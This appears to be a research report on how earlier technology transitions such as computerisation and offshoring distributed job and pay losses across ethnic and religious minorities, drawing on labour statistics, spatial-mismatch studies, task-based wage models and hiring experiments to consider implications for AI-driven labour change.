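# How earlier technology transitions spread their costs across ethnic and religious minorities, and what that implies for AI

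## The question, the terms and the data

A technology transition is a period in which a new technology, or trade that it makes possible, changes which jobs exist and who does them. The losses rarely fall evenly on ethnic and religious groups, and the group that loses most in one transition may gain from another. In *Robots as Symbols and Anxiety Over Work Loss*, the anthropologist Christine Walley describes two such transitions in American steel. In the late nineteenth century, mill owners mechanised partly to replace skilled, often unionised craftsmen with cheaper labourers, many newly arrived from Eastern Europe. By the time the mills around Southeast Chicago closed or shrank in the 1980s and 1990s, roughly a third of the steelworkers were white, a third Mexican American and a third African American. Workers of colour, who had only recently risen to senior positions in the mills and unions,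 suffered the heaviest losses of jobs and pay.

The transition to artificial intelligence (AI) could widen or narrow the differences between communities. It also revives an older dispute about churches, mosques, family networks and community training centres. Some people think these support workers who lose their jobs, while others suspect they make it easier for governments not to act.

### Four kinds of change

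Computerisation is the spread of computers into offices and factories, mainly from the late 1970s to 2000. It most hurt routine-intensive occupations, jobs that consist largely of tasks that follow set rules, such as filing, bookkeeping or machine operation. A typical example is the administrative assistant whose managers began typing their own letters on a personal computer.

Offshoring means moving work to another country, as when a clothing firm closes its sewing room, opens one overseas and lays off its sewing machinist. Economists can seldom observe offshoring directly, so most of them measure import competition, which is the pressure that foreign goods put on domestic producers. They gauge it by the growth of imports in the industries where people work. In the United States they often compare commuting zones, which are clusters of counties that share one labour market. Import competition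 is an imperfect measure of offshoring, because a steelworker can lose a job to imports even if the employer has moved nothing abroad.

Digitisation is the move of services, markets and decisions onto digital systems, including work platforms, automated lending and online benefits. For example, a ride-share driver may get every fare from an app. AI-driven labour change is the newest of the four transitions. An insurance clerk whose letters a language model now drafts may lose the job, or may keep it and handle more claims. Economists call the second outcome augmentation, meaning that the technology assists or changes a person's work without removing the need for the person.

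The same households can go through several of these changes. Walley describes one in which personal computing displaced an administrative assistant, whose spouse lost an industrial job and now drives for a ride-share company. The causes are also hard to separate. She attributes the first wave of American factory closures mainly to recession, an expensive dollar, deregulation, subsidised foreign rivals and new corporate models, with automation playing a minor role. Yet Gary Works in Indiana, which once had about 30,000 workers, made as much steel as ever in the early 2000s with 5,000.

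### Who counts as a minority

In this report, a minority is an ethnic or religious group that is distinct from its country's majority and whose members' work is covered by separate evidence. The groups that qualify differ between countries because each country has its own history of division and official categories.

In the United States, the main cases are Black and Hispanic Americans. American statisticians treat Hispanic origin as separate from race, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Race and Hispanic or Latino Ethnicity* explains, so they also count Hispanic workers as white, Black or Asian. Published comparisons of Hispanic and white workers therefore include many Hispanic workers in both groups.

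British Pakistanis and Bangladeshis are ethnic categories, but most of them are Muslim, so when an employer rejects an applicant from either group, it is hard to tell whether the objection is to ancestry or to faith. Catholics in Northern Ireland share a language and a skin colour with their Protestant neighbours. Religion there marks the community a person comes from, whether or not they practise it. Catholics were long outnumbered but are now about as numerous as Protestants. In Israel, Arab citizens differ from the Jewish majority in language and ethnicity, while ultra-Orthodox Jews belong to that majority by descent but differ in their way of life. Many ultra-Orthodox men study religious texts full time, and many of the community's boys' schools teach little mathematics or English.

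Minority status does not always mean a weak position at work. In the 2021 census of England and Wales, 34.3% of working Hindus and 33.4% of working Jews were in professional occupations, according to the Office for National Statistics (ONS). Among Muslims aged 16 to 64, only 51.4% had a job, against 70.9% of the whole population. The ONS attributes that gap to the large numbers of Muslims who were students or were looking after a home, in a group whose median age was 27. But this cannot explain the whole gap, because 6.7% of working-age Muslims were unemployed, against 4.4% overall. If students and carers who were not seeking jobs are left out, the unemployment rate was about twice as high for Muslims, at about 11.5% against 5.8%.

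### Exposure, displacement and the cost of job loss

Public argument about technology and work often runs together three quantities that can point in different directions.

Exposure is the share of a group's work that a shock could affect, or the degree to which the shock could affect the group's jobs or home area. UN News' *AI threatens one in four jobs* (2025) reports that the International Labour Organization (ILO) and a Polish research institute estimated that one in four jobs worldwide is potentially exposed to generative AI. They thought jobs were more likely to change than to be lost on a wide scale. *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure* (Párraga Pérez, 2025) notes that only 3.3% of workers fell into the highest category of exposure. Digital Watch's *ILO warns against treating AI exposure indicators as job-loss forecasts* covers a later ILO brief,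 which cautioned that such measures work as early signals but cannot show whether anyone will lose a job.

Displacement is the loss of a job, or of the need for certain hours of work, because of a shock rather than the worker's conduct. The official American count, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026), is narrower. It covers people aged 20 or over who lost or left a job because their plant or company closed or moved, there was too little work, or their employer abolished their position or shift. By that definition, 7.4 million people were displaced in 2023–25, of whom 3.3 million had been with their employer for at least three years.

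This count has two gaps that matter for minorities. It leaves out the self-employed, such as an immigrant shopkeeper whose customers have gone online or a ride-share driver who works as a contractor. It also has no category for jobs lost to technology or trade. Among the long-serving workers, 44.4% had lost a position or shift that the employer abolished, but nobody asked whether the reason was software, a foreign supplier or a bad year. Researchers have to infer the cause from the worker's industry, occupation or town.

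The cost of job loss is the earnings a displaced worker loses while out of work and through lower pay afterward. Two-thirds of the 3.3 million displaced workers had work again by January 2026. Of those who moved from one full-time job to another and reported their old pay, about 49% earned at least as much as before, down from about 62% in the survey two years earlier. The share back in work was 66.9% for white workers, 64.2% for Hispanic workers and 60.9% for Black workers. For Asian workers it was 85.3%, up almost 22 percentage points from the previous survey. Only 212,000 displaced workers were Asian, and such a large change in so small a group is a good reason not to rely heavily on one survey.

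How much a dismissal harms a worker depends on savings, age, the density of the local labour market and how well the worker's skills transfer to other jobs, according to Brookings' *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*. Employers' judgements also matter. Under statistical discrimination, an employer who cannot easily observe an applicant's ability relies on the average of the applicant's group, so a capable worker from a group with a poor reputation may take longer to find a job.

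High exposure to AI does not necessarily mean large losses for workers. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, scored 356 occupations on how well equipped their workers were to get through a job change. Of the 37.1 million Americans in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-average scores. Another 6.1 million, mostly clerical and administrative workers, were highly exposed and poorly equipped to adapt. Ranking ethnic groups by exposure alone would treat these two sets of workers as equally at risk.

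Pay records omit much of what can happen to workers after a plant closes, including illness and death. Walley cites a count of 800 deaths among the 2,400 workers of one Chicago steel mill in the eight years after it closed in 1980, many from stress-related illness. Without a death rate for similar men who kept their jobs, we cannot tell how many of those deaths the closure caused.

### Losing ground while the gap narrows

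The gap is the difference in employment or pay between a minority and the majority. It can shrink while both groups become worse off. Suppose that 60% of a minority and 75% of the majority have jobs, and that after a wave of factory closures the figures are 57% and 70%. The minority's employment rate has fallen by three percentage points, but the gap has narrowed from 15 points to 13. Growth can also raise employment in both groups while widening the gap.

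The choice of measure can determine whether the gap between minority and majority appears to narrow or widen. If employment falls from 60% to 50% in the minority and from 75% to 64% in the majority, the gap narrows from 15 to 14 percentage points. It widens in relative terms, because the minority's rate falls from 80% of the majority's to 78%.

Pay gaps can also mislead because they usually cover only people with jobs. Suppose three minority workers earn $10, $15 and $20 an hour, an average of $15. If the lowest-paid worker is laid off, the average rises to $17.50 and the group seems to be catching up, although nobody has had a raise. Averages can hide losses in the majority too. Walley points out that an average for white Americans combines the falling wages of those with little schooling with the incomes of a growing wealthy class.

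### Community intermediaries

A community intermediary is a group, rooted in an ethnic or religious community, that stands between the community's members and employers or the state. Mutual-aid bodies, such as burial clubs, church hardship funds and Jewish free-loan societies, pool money or goods to help members in hard times. Hiring networks pass on news of vacancies and vouch for applicants. Many are informal, such as a foreman who brings in his cousins or men who talk about work after Friday prayers. Training organisations teach skills or a language, and may arrange with employers for prayer times or separate classes for men and women. A large congregation can do all three.

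Walley observes that families and communities with fewer resources are less able to act as a safety net for others. If the members of a network all worked in the same mill, they lose their wages and their contacts together when it closes. The argument over the state's role is about crowd-out, in which one source of help shrinks because another has grown. Public benefits may shrink a church's hardship fund, or a church that helps many people may give a government an excuse to cut benefits.

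### What official statistics record

American labour statistics cover race but not religion. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Overview of BLS Demographic Data* lists sex, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education and veteran status among the traits it covers. The Census Project's *Federal Register Notice on the Current Population Survey and SPD15* (2025) quotes the official description of the monthly household survey, which likewise names race and origin but not religion.

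The law explains only part of this. Congress barred compulsory questions on religion in 1976, and the U.S. Census Bureau has cited the ban when telling inquirers to look elsewhere for such figures. But the ban still allows questions in voluntary surveys, as the Pew Research Center notes, and the monthly household survey is voluntary. Some of the resistance came from a religious minority. According to American Religious Ecologies' *Religion and the U.S. Census*, officials planned a religion question for the 1960 census, but the Bureau's director dropped it after Jewish groups objected that counting people by faith was reminiscent of Nazism.

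Even the record on race is patchy. The labour bureau's online series begin in 1954 for white workers, 1972 for Black workers and 1973 for Hispanic workers. For Asian workers they begin in 2000, after the main period of computerisation.

England and Wales have much better figures on religion. The census has included a voluntary question since 2001, according to the Office for National Statistics (ONS), and 94% of people answered it in 2021. The ONS also publishes *Religion by economic activity status, and occupation, England and Wales*, a dataset anyone can use to find out which jobs Sikhs or Muslims hold. It measures affiliation, so it doesn't distinguish devout worshippers from people who just tick their family's religion. Because the question was only added in 2001, there is no religious baseline for the years when computers first entered British offices, and researchers have to use ethnic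 group or country of birth instead.

The UK Data Service's *Religion in the 2021/22 Census* describes two questions on Northern Ireland's census form, one on a person's present religion and one on the religion they were brought up in. People can leave or join a faith, and losing a job may prompt them to. If researchers group workers by the religion they report after a factory closes, the groups may partly reflect the effects of the closure. Grouping workers by the religion of their upbringing avoids this problem, which seldom arises with race.

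France collects little data on ethnicity or religion, though more than its reputation suggests. Its statisticians rely on country of birth and nationality, according to Thao Khamsing's *Une nouvelle enquête Trajectoires et Origines, dix ans après la première* (2022), and French law generally forbids processing data that reveal ethnic origin or religion. The *Trajectoires et Origines* survey falls under an exception. It covered 21,800 people in 2008–09 and, by the count in Ined's *Trajectoires et origines 2* (2026), more than 27,000 in 2019–20, with questions on religion both times. Two rounds ten years apart can show that a gap has changed, but they can hardly date the change to a particular shock. Since 2025 the census has also had an optional question on parents' birthplace, which Insee's *Dossier presse Recensement 2025* (2025) justifies as a way to study differences by origin. About 80%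 of people answered it in the first year, while unions and anti-racist groups called it dangerous, according to The Connexion's *French census criticised for question on parental birthplace* (2026). A worker whose grandparents came from Algeria but whose parents were born in France is still counted with the majority in the census, though the 2019–20 round of *Trajectoires et Origines* did include questions on grandparents' origins.

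All this tilts the research towards Black and white Americans, for whom there are long data series and large samples. Adding a religion question to the American displacement survey would not help much by itself, because Muslims are roughly 1% of American adults. If they lost jobs at the average rate, about 33,000 of the 3.3 million long-serving displaced workers would be Muslim, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics withholds percentages for any group smaller than 75,000.

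How far the American findings apply to religious minorities depends on what caused each one. If Black workers fared worse because they were concentrated in certain factories, the same explanation should apply to Pakistani mill workers in Lancashire. A result that depends on American housing segregation is much less relevant to them. And no comparison of Black with white workers can measure how much a job-seeker loses by refusing Saturday shifts.

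## Why a shock that ignores ethnicity can still fall unequally

A new computer system or a cheaper import has no ethnic target, yet two groups can lose very different amounts from it. A group's loss is the product of three quantities:

loss = exposure × chance of displacement given exposure × cost of each job loss

In the invented example below, the cost of a job loss is a share of one year's earnings.

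| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Chance of displacement given exposure | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Cost of each job loss | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Loss as a share of the group's earnings | 0.5% | 0.77% |

The minority is less exposed but loses about 50% more than the majority. Counting dismissals would not show this, because 2% of majority workers lose their jobs (0.20 × 0.10) and slightly fewer minority workers do (1.92%). The difference arises entirely because a dismissed minority worker loses more than a dismissed majority worker.

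The formula is only an accounting tool. It assumes that exposed workers earn their group's average pay, and it leaves out people who keep their jobs but whose wages change. It is useful because anyone who uses it to claim that a group "loses most" has to specify which of the three numbers is responsible.

### Occupation and place

Exposure differs between groups partly because they do different jobs. Suppose new software could affect 60% of clerical jobs and 10% of all others. If 20% of majority workers are clerks, the majority's exposure is 0.20 × 0.6 + 0.80 × 0.1 = 0.20. If 12% of minority workers are clerks, the minority's exposure is 0.16. The software is the same for everyone, and the difference comes from earlier decisions about who became a clerk.

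A shock can also fall unequally because of where people live. Jencks and Mayer, in *Residential Segregation, Job Proximity, and Black Job Opportunities*, summarise the economist John Kain's 1968 argument that a growing share of urban jobs, especially in factories, had moved to the suburbs while exclusionary housing practices kept Black families in the central cities. Researchers call this spatial mismatch. The sociologist William Julius Wilson popularised the idea in *When Work Disappears* (1996), and added that people in neighbourhoods where few adults work also lose contacts who would tell them about vacancies.

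*Spatial Mismatch*, an article in the journal *Cityscape*, separates three claims that Kain made: segregation changes where Black people work, it raises their unemployment, and the harm grows as jobs leave the city. An early test went against Kain. Ellwood studied teenagers in Chicago, found that white youngsters tended to fill the jobs in Black areas where jobs were plentiful, and concluded that "Race, not space, remains the key explanatory variable."

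*When Work Moves* (Miller, 2018) has much better data on the third claim, covering 58 metropolitan areas from 1970 to 2000. When a workplace moved from the city to the suburbs, the Black share of its staff fell sharply, although its mix of occupations did not change. Across metropolitan areas, Black employment rates fell by 1.6% to 2.3% relative to white rates for every 10% fall in the central city's share of jobs.

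Jobs might have left some cities for reasons that were already hurting Black workers, so Miller also compared cities by how many interstate highways they got. Planners laid out these highways in the 1940s and 1950s mainly to link distant places. Cities with more highways lost a larger share of their central jobs, and Black relative employment fell there by about as much as the first comparison would predict. Miller's estimates imply that the movement of jobs to the suburbs can explain over half of the relative decline in Black men's employment. It remains unclear whether the obstacle was the commute, the difficulty of hearing about vacancies or the preferences of suburban employers.

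More recent evidence is quite different. In *Re-assessing the Spatial Mismatch Hypothesis*, Card, Rothstein and Yi examined 17 large urban areas between 2010 and 2018. If anything, Black workers lived closer to well-paying employers than white workers did, and in the older industrial cities they commuted only 86% as far as white workers. Differences in how generously Black and white workers' employers paid explained almost none of the racial gap in earnings.

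The two results conflict less than they seem to. Card and colleagues studied only people with full-time jobs, so their data leave out anyone whom distance kept out of work. They say that mismatch may still affect who has a job. Distance remains a good explanation of why Black employment fell when workplaces moved out of cities, even though it poorly explains today's pay gap among full-time workers.

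### Who goes first

When a shock leads to layoffs, many union contracts and company rules protect the longest-serving workers. These rules can put a group that employers used to turn away at greater risk, because a larger share of its workers will be recent hires. Suppose a firm dismisses a fifth of the people it hired in the past five years and nobody else. If half of its majority workers and 60% of its minority workers are recent hires, their chances of displacement are 10% and 12%, as in the table.

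Seniority can also favour a minority that entered an industry early and stayed. But it protects nobody when the whole plant closes, as Chicago's steelworkers of colour found, and workers lose it when they move to a new employer.

### What a lost job costs

Modest differences are enough to produce the costs in the table. Someone who spends two months out of work and then takes a 10% pay cut loses a quarter of that year's earnings. Someone who needs three months to find work and accepts a 20% cut loses 40%.

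Statistical discrimination can make the search longer. The employer combines an imperfect sign of ability, such as an interview score, with a belief about the applicant's group:

estimate = w × applicant's score + (1 − w) × group average

The weight on the score, w, is larger when the score is more reliable. Suppose two applicants both score 80, the employer believes that their groups average 70 and 60, and w is 0.5. The employer then estimates 75 for the first applicant and 70 for the second, so if the job requires 72, only the first gets it. This can happen even if the employer dislikes neither group, and the employer may be wrong about the averages.

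Statistical discrimination can arise even if the groups have the same average. Suppose both groups average 60, but the employer finds minority applicants harder to judge, perhaps because their schools and references are unfamiliar. It therefore gives their scores a weight of 0.25 instead of 0.5 and relies more on the group average. If one applicant from each group scores 80, the employer estimates the majority applicant at 70 and the minority applicant at 65. A minority applicant who scored 40 would get a higher estimate than a majority applicant with the same score, but this helps little when employers hire only from the top.

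Displaced workers are more likely to be judged by their group's average, because their old employer had years to learn what they could do and a new one has only a résumé. Employers' beliefs about a group can also sustain themselves, since people who expect to be judged this way have less reason to pay for training.

Distance from jobs can also lengthen the search for work. In *Job Displacement and the Duration of Joblessness*, Andersson, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2014) studied lower-paid workers who lost their jobs in nine metropolitan areas. Those who could reach more jobs from home found work sooner, and access mattered more for Black, female and older workers than for others. In the formula, where a group lives can raise both its exposure and the cost of each job loss.

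A displaced worker's pay cut depends on how much more the old job paid than the next best one. A cleaner who moves between two minimum-wage jobs loses little except pay for the weeks in between, while a machinist with a union wage and no degree may find nothing that pays close to the old job. Lazonick describes Black blue-collar workers who had no more than a high-school education but earned enough to give their families security, until the job losses of the 1980s and 1990s. People who have only recently got into good jobs can have the most to lose. But this pay premium may be smaller for the minority, as it was for Black workers in manufacturing by 2000, in which case each lost factory job costs them less.

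### When the price of a task changes

A pay gap can widen without anyone losing a job. *Task-Based Discrimination* (Hurst, Rubinstein and Shimizu, 2024) models how this happened to Black men in the United States. In 1960 they earned about 40 log points (about a third) less than white men with the same education. For small differences, a log point is roughly 1%. The gap had halved by 1980, but it was still about 20 log points in 2018, although surveys had shown a decline in prejudice and the gap in test scores had narrowed.

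The model treats every job as a bundle of four kinds of task:

- Abstract tasks require analysis, problem-solving or managing people, as in engineering and accountancy.
- Routine tasks involve exact standards or repeated movements, as in the work of bank tellers and machinists.
- Manual tasks need coordination of eye, hand and foot, as in driving a truck.
- Contact tasks mean dealing with customers or colleagues, as sales clerks and waiters do.

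Most jobs mix different kinds of tasks. A doctor's work is high in abstract and contact tasks, while a sales clerk's is high in contact tasks and low in abstract ones.

The model calculates the logarithm of a white man's pay. For each of four tasks, it multiplies the task's market price by the amount of that task in his job and by his skill at it. It then adds the four results to a base amount for the occupation and the year.

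A Black man may face three further barriers, whose size varies by task. He may have had less chance to acquire the skill, because of past or present discrimination. Employers may pay him less for the same skill, through prejudice or statistical discrimination. They may also keep him out of jobs that involve the task, or customers and colleagues may make those jobs unpleasant for him. The first two barriers reduce his wage directly, while the third affects it only by steering him into other work. The model also has a general barrier that lowers Black men's pay equally in every occupation. Each worker then picks the occupation with the best combination of pay, treatment and personal appeal.

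Now suppose that the price of abstract tasks rises by 0.1 for everybody. Suppose also, again with invented numbers, that white men's jobs contain 2 units of abstract work and Black men's 1.5, and that barriers make a Black man's skill count as 0.8 and a white man's as 1. White men's log pay rises by 2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.20, and Black men's by 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.12. The gap widens by 8 log points even though no barrier has risen. Five of those points arise because Black men do less abstract work, and 3 because they earn less for each unit of it.

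Hurst and colleagues estimated the real figures from census and survey data for 1960 to 2018. They took the task prices from white men's pay and occupations. They inferred the size of the barriers from how far Black men's jobs differed from those of white men with the same education, and used pay differences to separate exclusion from the other two barriers.

In 1960 Black men were under-represented in both abstract and contact work, by 0.25 and 0.21 standard deviations. By 2018 the gap in contact work had almost closed, but the gap in abstract work was about the same. Among male graduates, 12% of white men and 2% of Black men worked in sales in 1960, and by 2018 about 10% of each group did. White graduates were still twice as likely as Black graduates to be engineers. Exclusion accounted for almost all of the barrier to contact work, and Black men were most under-represented in states where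 white people expressed the most prejudice. Skill gaps accounted for about half of the barrier to abstract work.

The estimated price of abstract work rose from 0.75 in 1980 to 1.02 in 2018, while the prices of routine and contact tasks changed little. This widened the racial pay gap by 7.0 log points. About 45% of that effect came from Black men's smaller share of abstract work, 37% from their lower return on it, and 18% from people changing occupation in response. Falling barriers narrowed the gap by 5.4 log points over the same period, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. Between 1960 and 1980, the prices of the different tasks moved together, and falling barriers narrowed the gap by about 20 log points with almost nothing to offset them.

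Nearly all of the 5.4 points came from the general barrier, rather than from fairer treatment in particular kinds of work. That barrier is the part of the pay gap that tasks cannot explain, so a change in it could reflect less discrimination, better schools or a different minimum wage. Opening contact jobs did little to raise pay, because many of the men who moved into them had alternatives that were almost as good.

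The result on task prices is more reliable, since it also appears in a much simpler calculation. Hurst and colleagues applied white men's returns to tasks and education to Black men's actual jobs and schooling. The predicted gap widened by about 5 log points after 1980, but hardly widened when they held task prices at their 1980 level. Regional differences also fit this result. The actual gap widened by about 7 points outside the South, where discrimination had less room to decline, and narrowed by about 1 point in the South.

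A model of this kind can show whether a mechanism is large enough to matter, and what would have happened if one thing had stayed fixed. The results depend on assumptions that the data cannot fully test. Hurst and colleagues held the task content of each occupation at its 1977 level, chose particular statistical distributions for skills and preferences, and took their estimate of how strongly workers respond to pay from other research. They included only US-born Black and white men aged 25 to 54 who were not self-employed, so their figures do not apply directly to women, immigrants or religious minorities. They also took the rise in the price of abstract work as given, so the model cannot show that computers caused it. Dicandia's model of automation and racial pay gaps addresses the role of technology more directly.

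### Hiring for judgement

Hurst and colleagues inferred the barriers from people's jobs and pay, but an experiment can observe employers' decisions directly. In *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) sent 36,880 applications from fictitious new graduates to 9,220 US job advertisements in 2016 and 2017, four to each. The jobs were mainly in sales, finance, management and office work. A computer program assigned names, degrees, internships and skills at random, so "Darius Jackson" and "Jack Schwartz" had the same qualifications on average.

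About 16% of applications from white men led to a callback. The rate was 2.1 percentage points lower for Black men and 1.4 points lower for Black women, while Hispanic applicants had no clear disadvantage overall. Results varied widely between jobs. In management, Black men's callback rate was 5.1 points, or 43%, below white men's. In office and administrative work, the gap was 1.7 points.

Job titles alone do not account for this. Braun and colleagues grouped the advertisements by task and found two sets of jobs with similarly high analytical demands. In the set with little routine work, Black men's callback rate was 3.6 percentage points lower than white men's. In the more routine set, no group had a statistically significant gap. The proposed explanation is a form of statistical discrimination in which employers find minority applicants harder to assess. An employer can check a bookkeeper's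 accuracy against a standard, but has to rely on impressions to judge whether a graduate would make a good manager.

The experiment supports that explanation without proving it. Braun and colleagues could randomise the names but not the tasks, and jobs with different tasks also differ in pay, selectivity and type of firm. The estimated effect of routine content by itself was clearly different from zero only for white women, so the pattern is not specifically ethnic. An earlier experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, focused on 108 large firms, found no link between racial gaps and either analytical or routine content. Both experiments found more discrimination against Black men in jobs that involve dealing with customers.

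Because qualifications were randomly assigned, the study could also test whether they narrowed the callback gap for minority applicants. In jobs where hiring relied more on checkable criteria, an internship in sales or client work narrowed the gap by 4.1 percentage points, and programming and data skills narrowed it by 3.7, which was enough to close it. In jobs where hiring relied more on judgement, the same credentials did not narrow the gap. The difference between the two kinds of job is only just statistically significant, and new graduates are an imperfect guide to experienced workers. But if the pattern holds more widely, retraining will help displaced minority clerks least when the jobs still open to them are those where hiring relies more on judgement.

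## Computerisation in census and occupation records

Between 1980 and 2000, White American men moved out of routine-intensive occupations while a growing share of Black men worked in them, as Dicandia found in *Technological Change and Racial Wage Gaps* (2026). Under the standard economic account of computerisation, every group should have moved out of these occupations, even if some moved faster than others, because employers gave filing, payroll and the control of machines to computers as they became cheaper.

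Dicandia used the census and an annual household survey to compare Black and white male employees aged 20 to 64. The study stops in 2000, before imports from China surged, which makes it easier to separate the effects of technology from those of trade. It leaves out the self-employed, farm workers and women, although women held most secretarial and typing jobs.

### Which jobs count as routine

The US Department of Labor's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, in its 1977 edition, scores jobs by the abilities they call for. Dicandia took over an index that the economists David Autor and David Dorn built from three of these scores:

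RTI = ln R − ln A − ln M

RTI stands for routine task intensity, and ln is the natural logarithm. R, A and M are the job's scores for the routine, abstract and manual tasks described earlier, with finger dexterity counting towards R. Subtracting logarithms is equivalent to dividing, so the index ranks jobs by R divided by the product of A and M. A job is routine-intensive if it demands a lot of precision and not much else. For example, a job that scores 6 for routine content, 2 for abstract and 1 for manual has a ratio of 3 and an index of about 1.1. If its abstract score were 6 instead, the ratio would be 1 and the index would be 0.

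The ten highest-ranked occupations are butchers, secretaries, payroll clerks, bank tellers, file clerks, cashiers, typists, pharmacists, bookkeepers and postal clerks. The list includes pharmacists, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean low pay or little schooling. Dicandia counts the top third of occupations as routine-intensive, so small errors in the scores matter only for jobs near the cut-off.

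### White men left and Black men arrived

The share of white men in routine occupations fell from 23% in 1980 to 19% in 2000. The share of Black men had been rising slowly before 1980 and rose faster afterwards. In 1980 a routine job usually paid around the middle of the wage range, so getting one had been a step up for many Black men. Black men kept moving into this work as its prospects got worse.

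Dicandia found that part-time and seasonal jobs don't explain the pattern, because it also appears among men who worked at least 30 hours a week for at least 40 weeks a year. Differences in schooling can't account for it either, because the two groups diverged even among men with no more than a high-school diploma. Among men with some college education, both groups left routine work, though to different extents. At every age, White men's share fell and Black men's share rose, with the largest fall among the oldest men and the largest rise among those in their twenties.

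Household surveys also miss incarcerated people, and the share of Black men who were incarcerated rose from about 1% to about 4% over the period. If the missing men were mostly young, and young Black men were leaving routine work, the surveys could have shown a false increase in Black men's routine work by counting too many older workers. That is unlikely because the increase appears within each age group, though nobody knows what jobs the missing men would have held.

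These records are snapshots of different people in different years. They can't show whether Black men took jobs that white men had left, or whether older white clerks retired while young Black men started work somewhere else. They also don't show that computers caused the change. Discrimination was also declining, and Black men were moving into jobs dealing with customers, as Hurst and colleagues found. Cashiers and bank tellers do that kind of work and also rank near the top of the routine index. Some of the increase may therefore have come from employers opening jobs they had once kept for white men, which would fit the fact that the rise began before 1980.

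### Better schooling, worse-placed jobs

Black men's average hourly pay stayed roughly 20% below white men's through the 1980s and 1990s. But when Dicandia compared low-paid Black men with low-paid white men, and high-paid with high-paid, the gap had narrowed in the bottom half of the pay distribution, widened in the top half, and hardly changed at the median.

To find out why, Dicandia split the gap into two parts:

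gap = (X<sub>W</sub> − X<sub>B</sub>) × β<sub>W</sub> + X<sub>B</sub> × (β<sub>W</sub> − β<sub>B</sub>)

X stands for the characteristics of white (W) and Black (B) workers, such as schooling or occupation, and β for what each characteristic adds to pay. The first part is the composition gap, which exists because the two groups have different characteristics. The second is the returns gap, which exists because the same characteristic adds different amounts to their pay. Suppose 30% of white men and 20% of Black men are managers, and being a manager adds 0.5 to a white man's log pay and 0.4 to a Black man's. Management contributes 0.15 − 0.08 = 0.07 to the gap in log pay. Of this, 0.05 is composition (0.10 × 0.5) and 0.02 is returns (0.20 × 0.1).

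This arithmetic normally applies only to averages. To apply it to low and high earners too, Dicandia replaced each man's wage with a measure of how much he raises or lowers a chosen wage percentile.

Between 1980 and 2000 the returns gap shrank across most of the distribution, mainly through a term for race itself, which Dicandia treats as an imperfect sign that discrimination was declining. But changes in composition, mainly in occupation, pushed the gap wider. In the bottom half of the distribution, Black men's gains in schooling alone would have narrowed the gap, but the jobs they held worked against this. Clerical work, the most routine-intensive of the 12 occupational groups in the calculation, was the only one where changes in who did the work clearly widened the gap. Black men were also more likely to work in occupations whose relative pay was falling.

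Dicandia tested the role of computers more closely by comparing the third of commuting zones with the largest share of routine jobs in 1980 with the other two-thirds. In the more routine zones the pay gap narrowed only for the lowest-paid 40% of men, while elsewhere it narrowed for the lowest-paid 60%. At the bottom of the distribution, the returns gap changed by almost the same amount in both groups of zones, so the difference came from composition, as would be expected if computers were reshuffling jobs. But the zones may also have differed in other ways, including union strength and exposure to foreign trade, which Dicandia leaves to future research.

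### How a neutral technology could sort workers by race

In the usual models, machines replace people in routine work and no group's share of it can grow. Dicandia therefore built a model in which new technology makes a worker's ability matter less. For example, typesetting once needed highly skilled typographers, but desktop publishing software let less skilled people do the job and reduced the premium on a typographer's skill.

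The model has manual, routine and abstract jobs. In each of them,

value of output = α + β × ability

where α is what anyone would produce in that job and β is how much ability adds. Ability adds nothing in manual jobs, something in routine jobs and most in abstract jobs. As in the earlier hiring example, the model assumes that employers have noisier information about Black workers' ability, so their estimates for Black workers bunch around the average. Each worker takes the job that pays best given the employer's estimate. People with low estimates do manual work, people with high estimates do abstract work, and the rest do routine work.

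Computerisation raises α in routine jobs and lowers β. Some manual workers can now earn more in routine jobs, and some routine workers at the upper end can earn more in abstract ones. In an invented example, employers' estimates average 100 for both groups, with a standard deviation of 14 for white men and 10 for Black men. The lower limit for routine work falls from 99 to 96, and the upper limit from 116 to 110.

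| Share of each group | White men | Black men |
|---|---|---|
| In routine jobs before | 40.2% | 48.5% |
| Move up from manual to routine jobs | 8.4% | 11.6% |
| Move up from routine to abstract jobs | 11.1% | 10.4% |
| In routine jobs after | 37.5% | 49.7% |

The technology and the limits are the same for everyone. A larger share of Black men end up in routine work because more of them have estimates just below the average, which now allow them to enter it, and slightly fewer have estimates high enough to leave it.

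With other parameter values, both groups could leave routine work, or both could enter it. Dicandia's condition for the observed result is that more white men leave routine work than enter it and more Black men enter than leave. This nearly restates the result, so the model shows that noisier information could produce the pattern, but not that it did. The model also wrongly predicts that white men are more likely than Black men to do manual work. Dicandia addresses this by letting average ability differ between the groups, a difference that discrimination could itself cause by discouraging training. The model has no on-the-job training, and employers in it never learn how good their workers are.

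The hiring experiment by Braun and colleagues gives the central assumption some independent support, but it ran in 2016 and 2017, long after the period Dicandia studied.

### Late into routine work

A much longer record helps explain why Black men were still entering routine jobs in 1980. Gray, O'Keefe and colleagues (2024), in *Tasks and Black-white Inequality over the Long Twentieth Century*, followed the content of Americans' jobs from 1900 to 2021. They scored occupations on three scales:

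- Routine-manual work needs dexterity and an eye for whether parts match. Toolmakers and blacksmiths score highly.
- Physical work needs strength, climbing, reaching and stooping, as in plumbing or baggage handling.
- Analytic work needs education, numeracy and judgement against measurable criteria, as in chemistry or engineering.

Each score is a rank from 0 to 100 within the 1950 workforce. Throughout the wage data, which begin in 1940, analytic work paid the most, routine-manual work paid less, and physical work paid the least.

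In 1900 the average Black worker's job ranked at least 10 points higher on the physical scale than the average white worker's. By 1940 the gap was 20 points, because white workers had moved into less physical jobs and Black workers mostly hadn't. Black workers' jobs took until 1960 to become as light as white workers' jobs had been in 1900. Farming explains part of the gap, but some of it remains when Gray and colleagues leave out farmers and farm labourers.

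Routine-manual work grew slightly in the early 1900s and shrank between 1920 and 1940, when many people blamed machines for unemployment. Both changes mainly affected white workers because few Black workers held such jobs. From 1940 to 1980, Black workers caught up completely with white workers in routine-manual work, and between 1940 and 1960 the pay advantage it gave them over other Black workers grew. But routine-manual work began shrinking again in the 1960s. Black workers had only recently moved into these mid-level jobs when computers and automation arrived, and they were now as exposed as white workers.

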